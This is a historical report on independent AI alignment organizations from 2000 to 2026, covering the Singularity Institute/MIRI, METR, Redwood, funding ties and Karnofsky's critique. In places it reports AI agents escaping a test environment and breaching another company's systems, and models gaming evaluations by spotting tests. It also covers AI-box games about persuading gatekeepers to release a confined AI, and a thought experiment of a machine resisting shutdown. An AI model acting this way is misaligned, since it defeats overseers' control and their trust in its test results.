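# The founding of independent AI alignment organizations, 2000 to 2026

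## What counts as an independent alignment organization

An independent alignment organization is an organization outside the frontier AI companies whose main work is research on making advanced AI safe and controllable. Frontier AI companies are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. The first independent alignment organization was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. Dozens more have followed. Most are nonprofits funded by donations, and some that opened in 2026 started with grants of more than $100 million.

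### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, which may differ from what they literally told it to do. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) illustrates it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone instructs an extremely capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory would yield more paperclips than any less destructive plan. Preventing anyone from switching the machine off would also increase the yield, since a machine that is off makes nothing. Rewording the instruction does not easily fix the problem. If the machine is told to make one million paperclips and then shut down, there is always some chance that it has miscounted. Each recount makes success slightly more probable, so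 the plan that scores best is to convert the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. The harm requires no malice, only an instruction that omits nearly everything its author cared about.

Nobody has built such a machine, but the problem is harder to rule out by inspection now that people no longer build AI by writing out its rules. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. A training process adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") until the outputs improve. The training objective is the measure of success that these adjustments increase. Because the training process sets the weights, programmers cannot tell from reading them what the network will do in a new situation. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing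 at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Interpretability research studies which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behavior. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, especially whether it has dangerous abilities. A known weakness of evaluations is that models can distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this has become more common. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model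 to game them.

### Independent of whom?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in two outside organizations, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. OpenAI controlled neither organization and Redwood relied on charitable funding, but the investigators had access because OpenAI granted it. Control, funding and access are separate, so an organization can be independent in one and dependent in another.

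Independent alignment organizations differ on whether to take money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier ones, though it uses large amounts of free model time that the companies provide. In an earlier forum post under the name elizabethbarnes, METR's head, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was then open to gifts from individual company employees, as long as these excluded senior decision-makers and came to less than half of its funding. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit incorporated in 2022, charges companies that build frontier models under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, on the ground that free work would subsidize private firms. That argument has merit, but so does refusing payment, since an organization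 may be afraid to lose a paying client.

Charitable funding for alignment organizations is also tied to the AI industry. Redwood's grant of about $36.6 million in November 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which until that month was called Open Philanthropy. Its money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Much of the future funding would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which would provide $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. TNW concludes that if AI shares fell, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just as the case for it grew. The smaller budget follows directly, but the stronger case is less certain, since shares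 could also fall because AI was advancing more slowly than investors had hoped. There are family ties too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Companies have the most say over access, and the terms they gave METR in 2026 varied widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's researchers use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,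 Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave the six employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. The first large study after that was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, so it could warn readers that they could not check much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

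Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but whether it is operationally independent depends on how one regards the free model time it receives. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's own disclosures also mention strong social ties between some of its staff and company employees, and a shared research center, Constellation, where some company staff work. In accounting, having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest.

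AI companies can revoke METR's access to their models. This is a serious objection to treating METR like a bank supervisor, and METR's funding rules do not address it. It is a much weaker objection to calling METR an independent research organization. Similarly, a university historian who needs a family's permission to read its archive is in an awkward position, but does not work for the family.

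### The rule and the borderline cases

In this report, an organization counts as an independent alignment organization if no frontier AI company owns it or directs its work, and if its main work is research on making advanced AI safe and controllable. Fees, free model access and friendships with company staff do not disqualify it, but they affect how much weight its findings can carry.

University centers count when they have their own name, staff and budget and alignment is their main subject. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in 2016, is a clear example. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford is less clear, because it studied many large questions about humanity's prospects, but it belongs in the history for its influence on the early field. A professor who takes on a few students to work on alignment has not founded an organization in the same sense.

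Government institutes are harder to classify, and this report includes them as funders and partners, not as foundings. The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was later called the AI Safety Institute. It could qualify under the wording of the rule, since no company controls it and it does a good deal of technical research. But a state created it, pays for it and can redirect it when policy changes, so the main questions about the other organizations, who took the risk of starting them and who agreed to fund them, hardly arise. Government institutes are often both funders and partners. METR, for example, lists the UK institute among its donors and its partners.

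A for-profit startup can count as long as safety research remains its main work. Conjecture, founded in 2022, and the interpretability company Goodfire, founded in 2024, both sell or plan to sell products or services, and FAR.AI sells consulting. A startup that turned to building frontier models would no longer count, whatever its founders' reasons.

Training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, mostly produce researchers and contribute to research only indirectly. Under a strict reading, they fail the second half of the rule. This report still includes them, along with shared offices and incubators, because several organizations began in them.

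The most consequential exclusion is companies founded for the sake of safety. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, builds and sells frontier models, so it is one of the companies that the other organizations are independent of. OpenAI is excluded for the same reason, even though it began as a nonprofit and received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The *Timeline of AI safety* does list Anthropic among the new AI safety organizations of 2021, next to Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and its founders' motives may well justify that.

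The rule also leaves out safety teams inside companies, groups that work mainly on policy or advocacy, and academics who do relevant work under another name. Together they do a large part of the work on AI safety, so a history of independent organizations is much narrower than a history of alignment research.

### Why work outside, and what it costs

The usual argument for working outside the companies is that their incentives are different. Companies answer to investors, so when they work on reducing risk, they have reason to prefer solutions that also improve their finances, according to a grantmaker's page, *The case for independent AI safety funding*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, made the case more briefly in an interview quoted by TNW, saying "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Outside researchers can publish evidence that a model is dangerous without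 damaging their employer's product. They can also spend years on questions with no commercial use, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers.

This argument is about companies' incentives, and their actual conduct is more mixed. The same grantmaker credits DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with significant contributions to safety research, and OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its agents' breach. Independent organizations are also not fully free to publish when the evidence belongs to a company, as the redactions of November 2026 showed.

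Independence makes it harder to study frontier models and to recruit. Training a leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars, which hardly any nonprofit can afford, so outside researchers study smaller models, use the ones companies sell, or ask for special access and accept the conditions. elizabethbarnes explained that METR needs people who understand frontier safety research well enough to judge the companies' arguments, and that the companies are trying to hire the same people at "skyrocketing" pay. METR offers base pay competitive with the top AI companies, according to its *Careers* page, but base pay excludes company shares, which are the source of the fortunes that philanthropists now expect Anthropic's employees to give away.

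### The common account

Histories of these organizations are usually divided into periods. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of small groups that were funded by the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn and were close to transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. Universities and larger donors came next, and around 2021 researchers began leaving OpenAI to start their own organizations. Burden and colleagues describe a similar progression in the research, from speculation to decision theory in the 2000s and, after about 2014, increasingly to experiments.

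The table below combines the two and extends them to 2026. Its claims that foundings came in waves and that research moved from mathematical theory to experiments on language models both need testing. Any table of periods will make steady founding look like waves, because each row needs a start and an end date. And several of the largest organizations founded in 2026 were set up for theoretical work, which a reader would not expect from the last row.

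| Years | Typical founder | Main funder | Main kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | Writers and philosophers close to transhumanism | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn | Conceptual argument and decision theory |
| 2013–2019 | University academics | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy | Mathematical theory, with some early experiments |
| 2020–2022 | Researchers leaving AI companies | Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, briefly the FTX Future Fund | Experiments on language models |
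| 2023–2026 | Researchers from companies and from older alignment groups | Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving from November 2025) | Evaluation and interpretability of frontier models |

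## The Singularity Institute's first decade, 2000–2010

On July 27, 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a nonprofit in Georgia. They used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and they planned to bring it about by writing an AI that could improve its own design. Individual donors initially provided all of the institute's funding, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name.

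### From building the machine to making it Friendly

Yudkowsky had been publishing plans for a superhuman AI since 1998. In January 2000 he posted *The Plan to Singularity* to several transhumanist mailing lists. It describes an AI architecture called Aicore, a new programming language called Flare, and a technical path that includes a self-optimizing compiler. A "Singularity Institute" would handle the project's administration. On April 8, 2001, Yudkowsky announced in an email, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, that gifts to the institute were now tax-deductible. The institute had kept the plan's ambition. Its long-term purpose, according to a longer version of the notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, was to "directly implement the Singularity."

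Around the time of the founding, Yudkowsky stopped believing that a powerful enough self-improving system would turn out well without any special design. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at 16 and did not admit the problem until he was 20, that is, between September 1999 and September 2000. Timelines gives 2000–2003 as the period when he came to believe, more broadly, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

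The institute's tax filing for 2000 already gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the institute kept that wording until 2006. "Friendly AI" was its name for a self-improving AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. Charities complete their filings after the year has ended, so the institute may have adopted the word "Friendly" some months after it was founded, but no earlier filing exists that could show such a change.

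The institute had set out to write a particular program, but its filings show a slow retreat from building AI, and by 2010 it was mainly promising to understand such a program. In 2007 it undertook to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and added a second aim, to foster a research community. From 2010 it promised "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and also to support other researchers and generally improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

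### Seed AI and the first design for Friendliness

A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and modify its own program. Each modification that makes it a better programmer can let it make further changes that it couldn't make before, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that he thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, and he advised designers to allow for one lasting weeks or even hours. The resulting system could have nearly absolute physical power over the world.

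Yudkowsky had a second reason for planning around this scenario that applied even if it was unlikely. Engineers design bridges for far heavier traffic than anyone expects, and he argued that designers of Friendly AI should likewise plan for a far more powerful machine than they expect. He also reasoned that an AI that controls traffic puts a few million lives at risk, while a superintelligence puts billions at risk, roughly a thousand times as many. A 0.1% chance of superintelligence would therefore matter as much as the certainty of a traffic controller. He did not take the arithmetic literally, but thought it showed that designers should prepare partly according to the stakes. But this reasoning can justify preparing for almost any catastrophe if the imagined stakes are large enough.

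The assumption of a rapid takeoff ruled out most ordinary safeguards. Designers could not rely on the AI being too limited to get around its instructions, on feeding it false beliefs, or on someone shutting it down in time. The first version had to be free of unrecoverable errors. Designers also could not expect goodwill to appear by itself. *What is Friendly AI?* argues that complex motives will no more arise spontaneously in source code than pizzas will grow on palm trees. The essay uses this argument against stories of resentful robots, since resentment took millions of years to evolve, but it applies equally to kindness.

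Yudkowsky's design began with an ordinary account of goals, in which the AI predicts the results of each available action, adds up how desirable they are, and takes the action with the highest total. Most goals are subgoals, which matter only because they serve other goals. Subgoals ultimately serve "supergoals", which the AI pursues for their own sake. If a subgoal is mistaken, the AI can correct it by learning more about the world and finding that it does not serve the supergoal. A mistaken supergoal is much worse, because the AI has no higher goal to check it against and will treat any attempt to replace it as an obstacle.

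His answer was that an AI should treat the supergoals its programmers wrote as evidence of what they were trying to specify, rather than as correct by definition. A wiki summary on the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, calls this "external reference semantics." The AI then has a reason to accept corrections, because they give it useful information about what the programmers meant.

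This protects against typing errors but not against programmers who sincerely hold bad values. Another version of *Creating Friendly AI* on the same wiki describes two more layers that Yudkowsky added for this reason. "Shaper/anchor semantics" would let the AI look for the principles behind its makers' moral judgments and discover content that the makers did not know. "Causal validity semantics" would have it examine what led to its design, so that it could notice a mistake in the idea of shapers and anchors itself.

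In Yudkowsky's terms, these are problems of "structure", which means making an AI want to learn what is Friendly. He called particular moral decisions "content" and the ability to learn "acquisition", and thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. This focus on structure was an advance on lists of rules for robots, and the question of how to make a machine accept correction lasted longer than the design. The design was a prose outline that relied on the AI understanding what its programmers meant, and in 2001 nobody could write a program capable of that.

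### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a Friendly AI should carry out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind, which he defined as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI should act on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that it can predict them and different people's wishes agree. People's extrapolated wishes would also determine how the AI extrapolated them.

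Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, which he would ask for if he knew the facts. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. An AI that looked at how Fred's mind would develop should conclude that the murder is not part of his volition.

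Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much those wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He wrote that a young Friendly AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing when spread and muddle grow too large.

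Different people's wishes also conflict, and a simple majority does not settle the conflict. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gave no formula. With made-up weights of 1 for each person in the majority and 7 for each person in the minority, the minority would win by 70 to 60 in every hundred people. Blocking something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If our remote descendants would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, that is a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it.

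The same essay contains most of the serious objections to CEV. If 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to strip the other 20% of their say, or to allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but declined to prevent it with a bill of rights, because programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He also expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten.

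Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He saw a difficulty with this too, because a judge shocked by the future cannot easily tell whether the extrapolation is wrong or their own judgment is. An American of 1800 shown the America of 2000, for example, might well have rejected it, partly for the wrong reasons.

The method has further difficulties. Different starting definitions of "volition" might lead to different final answers, so the programmers would keep a large influence however modest they were. Predicting people accurately might require simulations so detailed that the simulated people were conscious, and forbidding such simulations might bias the result. The essay also doesn't explain how to build any of it. Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of the proposal within two days of writing it, making the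 rules for weighing wishes optional, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

Yudkowsky came to hedge his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) heavily. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, presents CEV as something to attempt only with an extremely advanced AI that one is extremely confident of being able to align with complicated targets. Meeting that condition would require solving nearly all of the alignment problem, so CEV is best read as a description of what success might be.

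### The AI-box games

Some people argued that a dangerous AI could be kept on an isolated computer and consulted by text. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would persuade people to release it, and between 2002 and 2005 he played a game to illustrate this. He played the confined AI and typed messages to a "gatekeeper", who only had to keep refusing to release it. Timelines records three games, against Nathan Russell, David McFadzean and Carl Shulman, and all three let the AI out.

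These games disprove the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, but they prove little else. Three volunteers are a very small sample, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else could judge what had persuaded them. He wrote in 2008 that he had lost two further games. Most importantly, the games tested one man's persuasiveness on people who knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in.

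### Software, Summits and money

The institute tried twice to produce software for advanced AI. It launched the Flare project under Dmitriy Myshkin in July 2001 and officially canceled it in 2003. The second attempt was OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the institute's director of research in 2007, led it from 2008, with a grant from the institute and a large body of code from the company Novamente. Google's Summer of Code program paid for 11 interns in the summer of 2008. The institute later played down OpenCog, and Goertzel left his post in 2010. That October he published a critique of his former employer titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)."

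The institute had more success attracting people and money. In an April 2003 update, Yudkowsky wrote that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers." Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The following winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and the institute raised the full amount. Thiel joined its board of advisors in February 2006. A reader commenting on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of an outside review of the institute's finances, doubted that Thiel would ever have supported an institute in Atlanta. Thiel's matching offer came after the move, which is consistent with that view but does not prove it.

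The first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI and related technologies, took place at Stanford in May 2006. The institute organized it with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and repeated it every year for the rest of the decade. The second, in San Francisco, drew about 600 people, according to Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (*Reason*, 2007). Admission was free until 2008. Brandon Reinhart examined the institute's tax filings for his review *SIAI* (2011) and found that the 2007 event cost $101,577 and the 2010 event made a surplus. Reinhart had no connection with the institute but decided to donate to it while doing the work, which may have influenced the review's praise.

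The table covers the years for which the filings give definite figures. The pre-2010 figures come from Reinhart's review and its draft. Those for 2010 come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, whose extracted totals begin that year. The figures do not include staff counts, so the last column gives what is known about pay.

| Year | Money | Paid staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About $32,000 in hand at the end of the year | Yudkowsky, through research grants (2002–2005) |
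| 2006 | Donations rise as large donors arrive | Key officers move to salaries |
| 2007 | $323,000 from three donors: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000) | Officers on salaries |
| 2009 | $118,803 lost to theft | Yudkowsky reported at about $95,000, including a month's pay that belonged to 2010 |
| 2010 | Revenue $914,898, of which $756,002 was donations; expenses $644,669 | Officers paid $201,200 in all; no other salaries |

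The institute was tiny for most of the decade. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), thanked donors for gifts as small as $10. The institute grew quickly after 2006, but it depended on a few wealthy donors, and Reinhart warned that losing one of them would mean cutting services.

In November 2009, an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that money had been embezzled from the institute. In its filing for that year, the institute attributed the theft to a contractor. It later attributed it to two former employees, against whom it won judgments for repayment. The institute had about $170,000 at the start of 2010, calculated by subtracting that year's surplus from its year-end assets, so the theft had taken roughly two-fifths of what it would otherwise have had. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, cited the theft as a sign of how little anyone had monitored the funds.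 The charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the institute in 2012.

### The Sequences and LessWrong

In his 2003 update, Yudkowsky also mentioned a book on human rationality, which he hoped would draw the attention of the programmers he wanted. The book began as posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. These posts, called the "Sequences", were a long series of connected essays on reasoning, probability, the mind and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts as the starting material for LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish their own essays. He finished the Sequences that April.

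Hanson was also the institute's most useful critic. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom." Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few insights into the design of minds might bring enormous gains. Hanson expected progress to come from many small contributions that spread between competing groups, as most economic growth has. The disagreement, which they did not resolve, matters for Friendly AI because the demand for a design with no unrecoverable errors depends on one machine being decisive and on there being no time to repair it. If Hanson was right, other people would have the time and power to correct mistakes.

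In 2009 the institute started a visiting fellows program for graduate and undergraduate students. *SIAI* lists that year's papers and talks by staff and fellows, including "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" by Carl Shulman and a mathematical paper by Peter de Blanc on whether expected utility converges for an idealized AI. The institute said that many of its fellows had first found it through LessWrong, and called the site a "key venue" for recruitment.

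### Was the institute alone?

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that "only the Singularity Institute" had tried to provide for the possibility that an AI's programmers choose the wrong morality. This was probably true of organizations, but individuals outside the institute were already arguing with the institute's views. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted for AI would be "completely unworkable". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard objected to this neglect of the political process, which he regarded as a fundamental error.

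In 2005 Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where it ran until 2024. AI was only one of its subjects, but as a university center it could offer academic posts and respectability. It was in touch with the Singularity Institute from the start. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that appeared in 2008.

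The Singularity Institute, a very small organization, was alone in the field for about five years. A sympathetic university center then opened, but for the rest of the decade the Singularity Institute was still the only organization whose main subject was making advanced AI safe. The two institutes were founded five years apart, by different people and with different kinds of support. They do not make a founding wave in that decade, though the usual histories describe one from 2000 to 2012.

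### Why there were no experiments

The institute ran no experiments on whether an AI would keep or lose good goals, most obviously because the AI it worried about, a seed AI that rewrote its own goal system, existed only as a design on paper. So did every proposed way of making one Friendly. Money was another reason, since an organization with $32,000 in the bank and one paid researcher could hardly run a laboratory.

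But Yudkowsky's theory was also an argument against experiments. In 2004 he said the easiest way to wipe out humanity was to try AI designs until something worked, without necessarily understanding why, and then let it improve itself. If one failure with a powerful system is fatal, nobody can learn from it. He also doubted that good behavior in a weak system would survive drastic changes in its intelligence. On those assumptions, it made sense to work out the theory first.

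The institute could have done more practical work than it did. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained to make people smile that ends up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Simple learning programs existed in 2004, and somebody could have built a small, harmless one with a badly chosen goal to see how it went wrong. Such a test would have revealed little about superintelligence, but it would have given other AI researchers something to examine. A reader of *SIAI Fundraising* complained that the institute seemed to do no software development or computer science research, and that its main products were philosophical essays and the Summits. OpenCog is a partial exception, though it was an attempt to build general AI and not a test of how to make it safe.

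### A community of founders and donors

By 2010 the institute arguably had little research to show, and its main achievement was attracting supporters. It had made a research community part of its official mission in 2007, and the evidence that it attracted donors is fairly strong. In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match gifts to the institute up to $125,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, Evans and the Thiel Foundation among donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000, and notes that Tallinn went on to co-found two other institutes concerned with human extinction. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which he began in February 2010, also brought in money. Timelines quotes a survey of people who gave more than $3,000 in 2013, four of whom had first come across the institute through the story.

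The Summits are weaker evidence. In an exchange with the institute that Open Philanthropy (2011) published, a skeptic observed that many impressive people had spoken at the Summits but few had explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. It is also hard to know how many people who passed through LessWrong would have reached the subject anyway, through Bostrom or their own work on AI.

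In December 2009, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. This was modest recognition for ten years' work. The institute had attracted readers and donors but had produced no technical result of comparable importance. In 2010 it had just had by far its highest documented annual income, but it had not yet shown that it could turn the money into research.

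## How the institute turned to mathematics, 2011–2016

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He argued that the institute's plan could make an AI catastrophe more likely, and that nothing in its record suggested it could carry the plan out. Within a year the institute had sold its conference, changed its name and committed itself to mathematical research. By 2016 that research had produced some of the best-known results in agent foundations, but the field's largest funder had reviewed it skeptically.

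### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligent AI, and that 100 of the world's most capable experts had checked the institute's formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. A proof shows only that a system meets some formal definition of safety, and the definition may be wrong. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that such mistakes are common in cryptography even after decades of practice. The AI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appears only after the AI has changed its surroundings. Launching the AI would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiments beforehand.

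Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer approach, which was to build AI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. An agent then performs the action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that very advanced AI could too. People could then use it to study the problem of Friendliness and to test proposed goals before giving them to any agent.

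Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's theory would ever apply to anything. He argued that it depended on a sudden jump to general AI, and that specialized programs might first change the world so much that earlier theory became useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed, and thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

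In the rest of the essay, Karnofsky argued that the organization's staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few outside achievements to support this. They spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training, although their stated purpose was to develop a theory of Friendly AI. They had few impressive endorsements and avoided projects that would let outsiders judge them. The 2009 theft had cost more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, and suggested that donors who cared about human extinction put their money in a fund for later use.

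### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and told him that his complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He reported that the institute had recovered several thousand dollars of the stolen money and now had at least three people checking its accounts.

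In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that when he phoned the institute's advisors, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky, also commenting there, wrote that he had known he could not run the organization, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

Muehlhauser did not concede that the institute had neglected its purpose. He argued that it had to build a movement first, because a research team needed at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of talented people who cared about the problem. He agreed with Karnofsky that Friendly AI was very hard, but thought this was a reason to work on it, since an AI that nobody had tried to make friendly would almost certainly be unfriendly.

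Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools himself. He argued that "Explain the plan to the user" is easy to write in English, but a programmer has to specify what counts as a good explanation. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. Rewarding the tool for plans that people find convincing would encourage it to mislead them, while rewarding it for accurate predictions might lead it to favor predictions that come true because people believe them. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same skills as designing a safe agent. Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the natural form of software. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell too fast for anyone to approve each trade.

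Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful and would be profitable. He was right about this. The first widely used language models answered questions and left people to act on the answers, but companies then turned the same kind of model into agents. Karnofsky was right about something at least as important, that researchers would have a long time to experiment on useful but limited systems, whereas the institute had argued for theory on the assumption that they might not.

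### The new name and the new plan

Muehlhauser had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became director that November, with no management experience. He wrote that his method was to read what experts said about a problem, consult people who had solved it before, and do what they advised.

On December 6, 2012, Singularity University (2012), an education company in California, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name, since the two organizations were easy to confuse. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on January 30, 2013. It had already spun off its rationality training as a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that after 12 years of building a community it was time to say "Mission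 Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new center at Cambridge, both more prestigious than MIRI, were now speaking publicly about the subject. MIRI divided its unsolved problems into "math problems", which could be stated precisely, and "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which were still too confusing for that. It hoped eventually to turn all the philosophy problems into math problems.

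The reasons for choosing mathematics were largely practical. Few people could do good research on AI strategy, and academics tended to reject its assumptions. A mathematician could work on a well-stated problem without accepting any of MIRI's views about the future. Mathematical work could also get the institute noticed. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. These were good reasons for a small institute with little standing, but they do not show that the problems mathematicians could already work on mattered most for safety.

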